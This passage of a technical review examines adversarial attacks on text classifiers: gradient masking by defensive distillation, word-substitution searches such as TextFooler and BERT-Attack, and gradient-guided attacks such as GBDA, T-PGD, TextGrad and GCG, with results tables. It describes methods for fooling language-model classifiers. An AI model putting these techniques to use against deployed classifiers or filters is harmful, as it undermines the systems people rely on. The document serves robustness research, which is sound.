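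Take a classifier with two classes. Let the margin $m$ be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other one, so the answer is right whenever $m$ is positive. The probability of the correct class is

$$p = \sigma(m/T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/T}}$$

and the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is $-(1-p)/T$. Suppose a text starts with a margin of 4. If one swap lowers the margin by 5, the margin becomes −1 and the answer is wrong at every temperature. An attacker who tries that swap will find it even with label-only access, however flat the loss was at the start.

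Now suppose that no single swap is enough, but that two swaps lower the margin by 2.5 each.

| Text | Margin | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=0.05$ | The same in single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0.982 | $1 - 1.8\times10^{-35}$ | 1 |
| After one swap | 1.5 | 0.818 | $1 - 9.4\times10^{-14}$ | 1 |
| After both swaps | −1 | 0.269 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ |

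At temperature 1, the probability falls after the first swap, so a greedy search keeps that swap and then finds the other. At temperature 0.05, single-precision (32-bit) arithmetic rounds the probabilities before and after the first swap to exactly 1. The slope calculated from them is 0, so a continuous attack doesn't move. The greedy search also finds no progress after one swap and has to choose among tied candidates. An overconfident classifier can therefore hinder a substitution search as well as a continuous attack.

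How much a search suffers without a useful gradient depends on the number of candidates. With 20 words and 15 possible replacements for each, there are 300 single swaps and 42,750 pairs. Testing every pair would find a successful one if it exists, but takes about 142 times as many runs as testing every single swap. If the attack needs three swaps, there are 3.8 million combinations.

The logits still show the progress. The first swap lowers the margin, after division by the temperature, from 80 to 30, so a search that ranks candidates by logits keeps the right one. More precise numbers would also help. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest rounding error as $2^{-23}$, or about $10^{-7}$, for 32-bit numbers and $2^{-52}$, or about $2\times10^{-16}$, for 64-bit numbers. 64-bit numbers would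 therefore preserve the change of $9.4\times10^{-14}$ after one swap, which is too small for 32-bit numbers.

A continuous attacker with white-box access can also undo the rounding by rescaling the logits, which an attacker who sees only rounded probabilities cannot do. Yu and colleagues build on an earlier method that divides the logits by the gap between the two largest before computing the loss. In the example, this changes the starting value from 80 to 1, where the probability is 0.73 and the slope is far from zero.

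### Testing candidates on the model

Trying every candidate is practical when there are few of them. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* allows at most 15 replacements per word, so a review of 200 words has no more than 3,000 single swaps. If an attack may use any token from a vocabulary of 50,000, a text of only 20 tokens has about a million. That attack must sample or shortlist its candidates, so a good gradient helps it more.

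Image attackers can test candidates too. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of attacks, includes one that makes random changes to an image and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradient. An attack thus resists masking by testing changes on the model, whether it changes pixels or words. Text attackers do this more often because they need to end up with real text.

Continuous attacks can also check their progress. Croce and Hein's version of projected gradient descent records the best loss so far, and when progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best point. This helps when the steps were too long, but if the gradient is misleading, the next step is still likely to go the wrong way because it also follows the gradient.

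### How useful is the gradient without masking?

Masking can only remove the help the gradient gives an attack. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* measured this help on undefended classifiers by comparing three ways of choosing word replacements from the same lists. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when the attacker could replace up to 20% of the words.

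| How the attack chose replacements | Fake news | Spam | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the gradient estimate alone | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| By the model's output, one word at a time | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| By gradient length for the words and the model's output for the replacements | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The attack that relied on the gradient estimate alone did worst on all three datasets, even though nothing was masking the gradient. The best attack used the gradient to pick which words to change and the classifier's output to pick the replacements. If masking left that attacker with only the output, success would fall by 11 to 20 percentage points. That probably overstates the value of the gradient, because the best attack also changed up to five words at a time. The paper suggests that some randomness left on in the classifier could hide the effect of changing a single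 word.

The gradient was more valuable in other settings. Ebrahimi and colleagues let HotFlip change up to 10% of the characters in news articles. With beam search, it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles. A greedy attack that tried random character changes without a gradient did much worse. The gradient doesn't explain the whole gap, because the greedy attack also tested only a sample of the possible changes and had no beam search. Still, a masked gradient would clearly have hurt HotFlip in its original form.

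Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, measured how well the gradient ranks swaps in Gemma 2 2B, a small, modern open language model. They wanted to find texts that strongly activate chosen features inside the model, to learn what those features represent. They used the same token search as GCG, though not for an attack. For 50 features, they took texts from earlier searches, sampled 64 swaps from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked best, and recorded which ones increased the activation.

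A swap near the top of the shortlist was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, so the gradient was a weak guide even before any masking. It still had some use, because a few very good swaps gave the top ranks a disproportionate share of the total improvement.

The even spread applies only within the shortlist, which is less than 1% of the model's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues sampled tokens from the whole vocabulary, they found more improvements among those that the gradient ranked well. They also sampled swaps from the model's own predictions of likely words, and many of these helped despite a poor gradient rank. The gradient tended to rank punctuation and formatting tokens in particular too low. Masking would therefore make such a search miss some of its best candidates, but many others would remain. These experiments tried to activate a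 feature, so they don't test whether the same holds for a search that tries to make a classifier give wrong answers.

### When greedy search is close to the best

A greedy search takes the best single swap at each step, so it may miss swaps that work only in combination. Finding the best combination is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* shows that greedy search still has a guarantee on some models, and the guarantee does not involve the gradient.

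Let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the attacker's chosen class that replacements at the positions in $S$ can produce. The guarantee requires $f$ to be submodular, meaning that changes have diminishing returns. If $X$ is a subset of $Y$ and position $i$ is in neither, then

$$f(X \cup \{i\}) - f(X) \;\ge\; f(Y \cup \{i\}) - f(Y)$$

so changing a word helps at least as much early on as it does after other changes. The score also never falls when more positions become available, since the attacker can leave a word as it is.

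Suppose the attacker may change $k$ words and the best choice would raise the score by $B$. If the search has raised it by $G$ so far, adding all $k$ of the best changes would close the remaining gap of $B - G$. With diminishing returns, at least one of them closes $1/k$ of the gap by itself, and the greedy step does at least as well. After $k$ steps, the gap is at most

$$B\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k \le \frac{B}{e}$$

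so greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible increase.

The paper proves that two simplified kinds of text classifier are submodular:

- **A convolutional network**, which applies a set of filters to short windows of words and keeps each filter's strongest response. The windows must not overlap, the final weights must not be negative, and every replacement considered must keep or raise the response of every filter. The proof leaves out dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and the softmax.
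- **A recurrent network**, which reads one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The summary must be a single number, the weights on the summary and on the output must be positive, and the activation function must never decrease and must be concave, so that it rises ever more slowly.

These conditions are too strict to cover the recurrent network in the paper's experiments, which carried a summary of 512 numbers instead of a single number. Neither theorem covers transformers, the networks behind current language models. The result gives a reason why greedy search can work well without a gradient, but the evidence that it does so on real classifiers comes from experiments.

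Leaving out the softmax also matters. In the earlier example, each of the two swaps lowers the margin by 2.5, which satisfies the condition. But at temperature 1, the first swap raises the probability of the wrong class by 0.16 and the second by 0.55, so the returns increase. If the numbers are exact, the search still picks the same swaps, because a higher probability always goes with a lower margin. Once rounding makes the first gain zero, the search can no longer rank the swaps, and the guarantee no longer applies.

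Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the drop in score and doesn't ensure that the classifier's answer changes. If the best combination of substitutions lowers a margin of 4 by 5, greedy search is guaranteed to lower it by only about 3.2. That could leave a margin of 0.8, and the classifier would still be right.

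## What happened when a masking defense was moved from images to text?

Defensive distillation almost completely stopped one of the standard attacks on image classifiers, but researchers later showed that it had mostly hidden the gradient. In *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Soll, Hinz and colleagues found that it did very little to protect text classifiers. They suggested that masking the gradient hardly affects an attack that swaps words. Their results fit that explanation, but also two others.

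### How defensive distillation works

Distillation trains a second network to imitate a first. An ordinary training label is hard: it names one class, such as "7" for a handwritten digit. A soft label is the list of probabilities that the first network gives, such as 60% for "7" and 40% for "1", and so also records that this 7 looks rather like a 1. Engineers first used distillation to copy a large network into a small one. The defensive version keeps both networks the same size and has four steps:

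1. Train the first network with its softmax at a high temperature $T$, such as 20.
2. Run it on the training data at the same temperature and save the probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train the second network on the soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* argued that distillation makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. If the logits stay fixed, raising the temperature shrinks the derivative of every output probability. According to the paper, the network's weights would preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1.

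However, Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that training rewards confident correct answers, so a network whose logits are divided by $T$ learns to make them about $T$ times larger. When the temperature is set back to 1, the logits are no longer divided, and the network becomes extremely confident. In their experiment with $T=100$, the absolute values of a network's logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 without distillation.

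With two classes, the effect on the gradient is easy to calculate from the margin $m$ and the probability $p$ of the correct class. At temperature 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p)\,\nabla_x m$$

Distillation at $T=20$ raises a margin of 4 to about 80, so $1-p$ falls to about $10^{-35}$, as it would if the ordinary network ran at temperature 0.05. The margin also becomes about 20 times steeper, but this offsets little of the drop. At $T=100$, $1-p$ is about $10^{-174}$, far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic (about $10^{-45}$), so the computed gradient is exactly zero.

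### Success and defeat on images

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* tested the method against an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attack uses the gradient to score pixels by how much changing them would help a chosen wrong class, sets the highest-scoring ones to a fixed value, and repeats. An attempt failed if it needed to change more than 112 input values, or 14% of an MNIST digit. The table gives success rates over 900 attempts, one for each of nine wrong classes on 100 images.

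| Temperature in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 47.6% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 18.2% |
| 40 | 0.5% | 9.3% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 5.1% |

Accuracy on unchanged images moved by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients shrank as the calculation above predicts. At $T=100$, the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. The paper presented this as a sign of robustness. It also reported that making a digit adversarial now required changing 14% of its pixels instead of 1.6%, but this measurement used the same attack, so it could not detect adversarial examples that the attack missed.

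Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples by making small changes to an existing attack. They divided the logits by the distillation temperature $T$ before the softmax, which restored the gradient, and simplified the rule for scoring pixels. Against an MNIST network distilled at $T=100$, the new attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, but they had tuned it for distilled networks, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation made the network more vulnerable.

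Their longer paper of the same year, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), introduced three stronger attacks that use differences between logits and so avoid the softmax. All three succeeded on every image tested from both datasets. The attack designed to change the fewest pixels had to change 19 on a distilled MNIST network and 16 on an ordinary one. For another of the attacks, the size of the change needed was almost uncorrelated with the distillation temperature, which ranged from 1 to 100. Adversarial examples also transferred from an ordinary network to a distilled one, and all of them transferred once the ordinary network misclassified them confidently enough.

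Some of the older attacks' failures had causes other than zero gradients. One version of the pixel-scoring attack failed even though it computes its gradient from the logits, where the gradient does not vanish. Carlini and Wagner blame its scoring rule, which gives the logit of a class with no chance of winning the same weight as a logit that could change the answer. Distillation enlarges the logits and therefore the irrelevant differences among them, so the attack rejects useful pixels. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the single-step sign attack still failed after they divided the logits by $T$. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that attacks older and simpler than theirs can also get past distillation.

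### A first trial on discrete inputs

Distillation had already done poorly on inputs that an attacker cannot change gradually. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) attacked networks that detect malicious Android apps. Each network's input was a list of ones and zeros showing which features an app has, such as a particular system call. The attack used the gradient to choose a limited number of features to add, and removed none so that the app would keep working. It got up to 85% of malicious apps past an undefended network. Distillation lowered the success rate, but Grosse and colleagues call the improvement "rather small".

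This attack stops when the gradient shows no feature worth adding, so it would have failed immediately if distillation had reduced every gradient to zero. The distilled malware detectors must often have kept a usable gradient. A defense that masks gradients in image models may therefore mask them much less in another kind of network.

### The experiment on text

Soll and colleagues were the first to try defensive distillation on text classifiers. They used a small convolutional network with one layer of filters spanning three, four or five words, and represented each word with a pretrained embedding of 300 numbers. One task was to sort news articles from the AG corpus into world, entertainment, sports and business, with 16,000 articles for training and 1,600 for testing. The other was to classify Amazon movie reviews as positive or negative, with 4,000 for training and 400 for testing.

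They adapted their attack from *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017). The attack goes through a text one word at a time, starting with the most important word as measured by the gradient. If the word is an adverb, the attack deletes it. Otherwise, it picks a new word from a pool of synonyms, common typos and words found in only one class of the training texts. It replaces the original word with the new one, unless the original is an adjective and the new word is an adverb, in which case it inserts the adverb before the adjective. The attack stops when the classifier's prediction changes.

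| | No distillation | $T=10$ | $T=20$ | $T=30$ | $T=40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AG news** | | | | | |
| Accuracy without an attack | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.8% | 73.9% | 74.4% |
| Attack success | 98.2% | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Mean number of changes | 3.52 | 4.47 | 4.18 | 4.13 | 3.94 |
| Transfer success | 36.9% | 32.3% | 33.1% | 32.5% | 33.7% |
| **Amazon reviews** | | | | | |
| Accuracy without an attack | 88.5% | 79.8% | 82.5% | 79.5% | 78.0% |
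| Attack success | 98.4% | 96.1% | 96.6% | 97.4% | 96.6% |
| Mean number of changes | 14.76 | 19.29 | 18.39 | 18.47 | 17.31 |
| Transfer success | 25.0% | 21.8% | 19.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |

At $T=20$, distillation had cut the success rate of the image attack on CIFAR-10 from 87.9% to 18.2%. It cut the success rate of the text attack on AG News only from 98.2% to 98.1%. If the attack ran only on texts that the classifier got right, accuracy under attack was about 1.4% without distillation on both datasets, and at most about 3% with it. Distillation also lowered the classifier's accuracy on unattacked Amazon reviews by 6 to 10.5 percentage points, far more than the image classifiers had lost.

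For the transfer test, the team built adversarial texts on an undefended network and tried them on the distilled ones. The "no distillation" column shows how the same texts did on other undefended networks. Masking cannot affect this test because it never uses the distilled network's gradient. Success rates were at most about 5 points lower on the distilled networks, which suggests that distillation did little to remove adversarial examples. The rates were low on all the networks, perhaps because the attack stops as soon as the answer changes. On images, Carlini and Wagner found that examples that only just fool one network transfer less often.

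### Does the gradient's role explain the result?

Soll and colleagues hypothesize that masking works against attacks that add the gradient to the input, whereas their attack uses the gradient only to measure how important each word is, so its exact values matter little. They note that Carlini and Wagner recovered a usable gradient from distilled image networks, and suspect that other masking defenses would fail on text as well.

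The formula for the gradient partly supports this. The factor $1-p$ is the same for every word in a review, so overconfidence doesn't change the words' ranking by gradient size until the gradients round to zero.

The image experiments are harder to reconcile with that explanation. The attack that distillation stopped on images also used the gradient only to choose what to change, and never added it to the image. The 112-value limit doesn't fully explain why the attack failed, because Carlini and Wagner counted a success however many pixels had changed and still report that every earlier attack failed on distilled networks. A likelier difference is what each attack does when the gradient is useless. The image attack changes a pixel only if the gradient indicates that this will help, so it changes nothing when the gradients are zero, whereas the word attack can still work through the text in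 an arbitrary order.

It is also a little unclear how the text experiment used the gradient. Samanta and Mehta's original algorithm uses it both to decide which words to change first and to choose each replacement from the pool. Soll and colleagues say that their version uses the gradient only to measure word importance, but they do not explain how it picks a replacement.

### No limit on the number of changes

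Soll and colleagues state no limit on how many words the attack may change, and the algorithm they adapted has none. An attack that keeps inserting words typical of another class will eventually change almost any classifier's answer, whether or not its gradients are masked. Success rates of 96% to 98% are therefore weak evidence that masking did not matter.

The number of changes is more informative. Distillation raised the mean by 12–27% on AG news and by 17–31% on the Amazon reviews. The median on the Amazon reviews was only 3 changes without distillation and 4 with it, so a few very long attacks pull these means up. With a limit of three changes, at least half of the successful attacks on the undefended network would still have worked, but at most half of those on the distilled networks. A strict limit would have shown some benefit from distillation, though the medians aren't enough to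 determine how much.

Masking probably did not cause the increase. Higher temperatures should mask the gradient more and so make the attack waste more changes, but on both datasets the attack needed the most changes at $T=10$ and the fewest at $T=40$. The paper gives a single figure for each temperature, without any measure of spread, so these differences may be chance variation between networks.

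### Was the gradient masked at all?

Nobody measured the gradients or logits of the distilled text classifiers or ran a continuous attack on them, so it is unclear whether distillation had its usual effect. It may not have, because the first network seems to have been trained differently than in the original method. Soll and colleagues write that this network "is trained as usual" and that they then compute its soft labels at a high temperature. In the original method, the first network also trains at the high temperature, which makes its logits large, and the second network then copies them.

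Suppose that ordinary training gives a two-class network a margin of 4. Soll and colleagues trained the second network on a mixture of 90% soft labels and 10% hard labels. If both parts of the loss use temperature $T$, a network that fits the mixture exactly ends up with these margins at temperature 1:

| $T$ | First network also trained at $T$ | First network trained at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
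| 10 | 41 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 82 | 7.7 |
| 40 | 164 | 11.7 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, $p$ rounds to exactly 1 when the margin passes about 17. All the margins in the middle column are well above that, and all those in the last column are below it. If the description is exact, the text classifiers' gradients were smaller than usual but not zero, and the word order would have stayed intact. But the description may be a loose summary of the standard method, in which case the masking could have been as strong as on images.

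### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find the cause, a researcher would train a text classifier with and without distillation, then record the logits and gradients of both versions. A continuous attack on each version's embeddings would show whether the gradient was masked, especially if repeated with the logits divided by $T$. Running the word attack on both versions, changing words first in the usual order and then in a random order, would show how much the gradient contributes. Counting successes within one, two or five changes would remove the effect of unlimited editing.

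| Explanation | Continuous attack on the distilled network | Gradient order compared with random order | Success within a few changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, but word order matters little | Fails until the logits are divided by $T$ | About equal on both networks | Similar on both networks |
| Hardly masked | Works | Equally helpful on both networks | Similar on both networks |
| Masked, but unlimited changes hid the effect | Fails until the logits are divided by $T$ | Helpful only on the undefended network | Lower on the distilled network |

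No published study appears to have run this comparison on a distilled text classifier. In the closest study, *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) made text classifiers overconfident by changing only the temperature, without distillation. Several attacks that swap words or characters then did much worse. Those attacks depend on the classifier's output scores, whereas the attack that Soll and colleagues describe needs only the gradient and the final answer.

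## Did attackers turn to substitution search because gradients were masked?

Attackers mostly did not turn to substitution search because gradients were masked. Researchers developed it between 2018 and 2020 and tested it mainly on ordinary classifiers, which had no masking defense to get around. They swapped whole words because text is discrete, and they did not use gradients because they assumed the attacker could not see inside the model. Later attacks used gradients again and often did better than search on the same kinds of classifier, so those classifiers' gradients were useful.

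### Four search attacks

A word-level search attack proposes replacements for each word, then looks for a combination of them that changes the classifier's answer. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) describe many attacks of the period this way in *TextGrad*.

| Attack | Year | Source of replacements | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search (Alzantot and colleagues) | 2018 | Words with nearby embeddings, filtered by a language model | Keeps a population of changed texts and builds new ones from the best |
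| Probability-weighted word saliency (Ren and colleagues) | 2019 | WordNet, a database of synonyms | Greedy |
| TextFooler (Jin and colleagues) | 2019 | Words with nearby embeddings, from a set built for finding synonyms | Greedy |
| BERT-Attack (Li and colleagues) | 2020 | Words that BERT predicts at that point in the sentence | Greedy |

BERT is a language model trained to fill in missing words. Researchers often turn it into a classifier by training it further on labeled texts. BERT-Attack uses one copy of BERT to propose words for an attack on another copy.

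All four attacks rely on the target's output scores. Almost every new attack took its replacements from a different source, while the search stayed greedy after 2018. The researchers were apparently working hardest on finding replacements that fit the sentence and keep its meaning, which is a problem whether or not gradients are masked.

### How TextFooler works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler for attackers with score access. It first measures how important each word is. Let $F_y(x)$ be the classifier's score for the correct class $y$ on text $x$, and let $x_{\setminus i}$ be the text without word $i$. The importance of the word is

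$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

If deleting the word changes the predicted class, the attack adds the gain in the new class's score to the word's importance. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a score of 0.90 for "negative", the correct class, and 0.10 for "positive". If deleting a word lowers the "negative" score to 0.70, the word's importance is 0.20. If deleting another word lowers the "negative" score to 0.40 and raises the "positive" score to 0.60, that word's importance is 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.

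The attack then has four steps:

1. Sort the words by importance, leaving out very common words such as "the".
2. For the most important word, list up to 50 words with the closest embeddings.
3. Drop candidates that are a different part of speech, and those that change the meaning of the text too much according to a separate model that compares sentences.
4. Run the classifier on each remaining candidate. If any of them changes the answer, choose the one that best preserves the meaning and stop. Otherwise, keep the one that lowers the correct class's score the most and go on to the next word.

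Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
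| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

Older networks did worse. The accuracy of a recurrent network on IMDB fell from 89.8% to 0.3% when the attack changed 5.1% of the words. Genetic search had succeeded against a recurrent network on 97.0% of IMDB reviews, but it changed 14.7% of the words.

The attack's success depends heavily on how it ranks words. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random and changed the same share of them, BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on the film-review sentences and from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News. Soll and colleagues suspected that masking does little to an attack that uses the gradient only to rank words, but an attack limited to a fixed number of changes can lose most of its effectiveness if its ranking is bad. TextFooler avoids the risk that masked gradients will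 spoil its ranking because it ranks words using the model's scores.

### The reasons the researchers gave

The TextFooler paper never mentions gradient masking. It says that text is harder to attack than images because text is discrete, and that attackers commonly have no access to a model's architecture or parameters. It adds that an attacker with white-box access could easily find the important words by inspecting the gradients. Jin and colleagues therefore thought gradients would help attackers who could obtain them. Masking is a different problem, because the attacker can compute the gradient but it doesn't help.

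TextFooler tries whole-word substitutions instead of taking small steps because text is discrete. It does not use the gradient because its attacker lacks the access to the model needed to compute one. Discreteness alone does not rule out using the gradient, since HotFlip also makes discrete changes and uses the gradient to choose them.

Jin and colleagues also accepted a weaker attack to get texts that people would still read in the same way. TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on the film-review sentences to 11.5%, but would have lowered it to 6.2% without the sentence-comparison check. In their test, people gave attacked film-review sentences the same label as the originals 92% of the time.

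Later papers also attribute the other search attacks to the discreteness of text. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, write that researchers turned to word replacement because they couldn't apply gradient descent to text and had no simple measure of how noticeable a change is. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, give much the same account. Both teams were presenting their own gradient-based attacks, so they had a reason to stress an obstacle they had overcome. They were also describing rivals' work, so their accounts are weaker evidence of motive than what Jin and colleagues wrote about their own attack.

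Soll and colleagues offered masking in 2019 as a reason defensive distillation had failed against an existing word-swapping attack. The connection between masking and the choice of attack was closer for images, where Uesato and colleagues used a gradient-free attack to test defenses that might be hiding the gradient.

### Attacks that see only the label

Some attackers can see only the model's predicted label, not its scores. TextFooler's word ranking doesn't work for them, because deleting one word usually leaves the label unchanged, so most words tie.

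Yuan and colleagues describe two attacks from 2021 that use only the model's output labels. Maheshwary and colleagues first replace words, with little regard for meaning, until the label changes. They then use a genetic search to find a text that is closer in meaning to the original but that the model still gets wrong. The attacker can measure closeness without the target model, and so needs the label only to check that each candidate still works. Chen and colleagues instead train a separate model to carry out the attack. They use imitation learning, in which a model learns by copying examples of the desired behavior.

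Limited access to the model is again the reason for these attacks. Yuan and colleagues describe the label-only setting as harder and less studied than the setting where attackers can see the model's scores.

### Bringing the gradient back

In 2021 and 2022, three teams found ways to follow the gradient and still produce text. Each replaced the choice between tokens with a continuous variable.

**GBDA**, the attack by Guo and colleagues, searches for a set of probabilities instead of a single text. At each position $i$, it gives every token $j$ in the vocabulary an adjustable weight $\Theta_{ij}$. It turns the weights into probabilities and feeds the model a blend of embeddings:

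$$\pi_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\Theta_i + g_i}{T}\right), \qquad e_i = \sum_j \pi_{ij} W_j$$

Here $g_i$ is random noise, $T$ is the temperature and $W_j$ is the embedding of token $j$. Suppose one token's embedding is (0, 0) and another's is (2, 0). The blend is (0.6, 0) when their weights are 70% and 30%, and (0.62, 0) when they are 69% and 31%. Because a small change in the weights moves the blend slightly, the loss has a gradient with respect to the weights. The blend lies close to a real token's embedding when the temperature is low.

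The loss also includes terms that keep the text fluent and close in meaning to the original. After 100 steps, the attack draws up to 100 real texts from the probabilities and, like a substitution search, tests them on the model, stopping when one fools it.

Guo and colleagues also tried a version for attackers who can see only the target model's predicted labels. It optimizes the probabilities on another model, GPT-2, and tests up to 1,000 samples from them on the target. The table shows BERT's accuracy under each attack.

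| Dataset | No attack | GBDA, white-box | GBDA, from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 3.5% | 8.8% | 10.6% | 12.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3% | 4.4% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.0% | 1.8% | 8.5% | 11.4% | 13.6% |

On Yelp, the transferred attack did better than the direct one. With image models, this result can be a sign of masking, but here the transferred attack had ten times as many draws and produced texts less similar to the originals. On the other two datasets, the direct attack did better despite having fewer draws.

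**T-PGD**, by Yuan and colleagues, takes small steps in the embeddings and uses a language model's output layer to turn the result back into words. A single step is often too small to change any word, so the attack continues from the shifted embeddings rather than those of the decoded text. This lets the steps add up until a word changes.

T-PGD computes its gradient on the attacker's own copy of BERT and needs only labels from the target, so masking the target's gradient would not interfere with that computation. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, T-PGD fooled a BERT classifier on 97.0% of texts, compared with 90.4% for BERT-Attack and 85.4% for TextFooler. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with random noise of the same mean and variance, success fell to 47.5%. The gradient clearly helped, although random noise followed by decoding still fooled the classifier almost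 half the time.

Many of these successes may not be real adversarial examples, because the attacks sometimes changed the text's meaning. People correctly labeled 92% of a sample of original SST-2 sentences, but only 68% of those changed by T-PGD and 48% of those changed by BERT-Attack. T-PGD's advantage may therefore be larger than its success rate indicates, but both attacks succeed less often than reported.

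**TextGrad**, by Hou and colleagues, starts from a list of candidate words, as a substitution search does, and chooses among them using projected gradient descent. It has one variable for whether to change each position and another for each candidate at that position. These variables would normally be 0 or 1, but TextGrad lets them take any value in between and treats them as probabilities. At each step, it samples 20 real texts, averages their gradients, adjusts the probabilities and moves them back within their limits.

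The comparison covered SST-2, AG News and three datasets in which the classifier judges how two texts are related (MNLI, RTE and QNLI). Search attacks could change up to 25% of the words, and TextGrad could change at most that many tokens. The table gives success rates against BERT.

| Attack | Uses the gradient | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Yes | 56.1% | 54.4% | 45.5% | 48.1% | 49.3% |
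| TextFooler | No | 82.8% | 74.8% | 59.6% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| BERT-Attack | No | 86.4% | 88.8% | 64.6% | 63.9% | 62.4% |
| Greedy search with TextGrad's candidates | No | 87.8% | 88.2% | 60.7% | 68.0% | 60.4% |
| BBA | No | 86.0% | 82.9% | 60.7% | 60.3% | 74.7% |
| GBDA | Yes | 85.7% | 93.4% | 68.2% | 63.5% | 70.3% |
| TextGrad | Yes | 93.5% | 94.1% | 71.9% | 70.5% | 74.5% |

TextGrad did best on every dataset except AG News, where BBA, a query-based attack from 2022, was slightly ahead. The greedy search is the most informative comparison because it chose from the same kind of candidates as TextGrad. TextGrad beat it by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points.

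The gradient helped most when the attacker could change few words. On SST-2, with a limit of 5% of the words, TextGrad succeeded 31.6% of the time and the best search attack 20.1%. With a limit of 30%, the rates were 95.8% and 92.0%. TextGrad took 3.7 seconds per text, while TextFooler took 1.0 and BERT-Attack 1.7, so some of TextGrad's advantage may come from extra computation.

HotFlip came last on all five datasets even though it uses the gradient. It estimates the effect of a whole swap from one gradient, while TextGrad recomputes the gradient after each small adjustment. Early gradient attacks on text may therefore have been weak because of how they used the gradient rather than because of masking.

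### Were the classifiers' gradients masked after all?

Overconfidence can mask even an ordinary classifier's gradient. Results from GBDA and TextGrad don't rule this out, because both attacks avoid the softmax by using the difference between logits as their loss. T-PGD provides better evidence because it follows the gradient of the ordinary loss on an ordinary BERT classifier, and using that gradient doubled its success rate compared with using noise. T-PGD also divides the gradient by its length, so a small gradient alone would not have stopped it.

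One result does look like masking. Hou and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers trained with ASCC, a defense that adds adversarial changes to the embeddings during training. On SST-2, the defense cut GBDA's success rate from 85.7% to 27.7%, while every query-based attack stayed above 80%.

But TextGrad still succeeded 92.0% of the time, and HotFlip's success rate rose from 56.1% to 61.6%. Both depend on the gradient, so ASCC can't have made it useless everywhere. A likely explanation is that GBDA computes the gradient at blends of embeddings, whereas TextGrad and HotFlip compute it at the embeddings of real text. ASCC's training may have made the model robust to such blends, or made the gradient misleading only there. Either way, an attacker could avoid the problem by computing the gradient on actual words.

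### Random tokens against gradient-guided tokens

GCG uses a language model's gradient to shortlist token substitutions. If that gradient were masked, GCG should do little better than a search that picks tokens at random.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of attack on open language models converted into classifiers. The random attack, RandomToken, adds ten random tokens to the text and draws ten new ones if the model still classifies it correctly. GCG also adds ten tokens, but in each round it tests 128 single-token swaps from a gradient-based shortlist and keeps the best.

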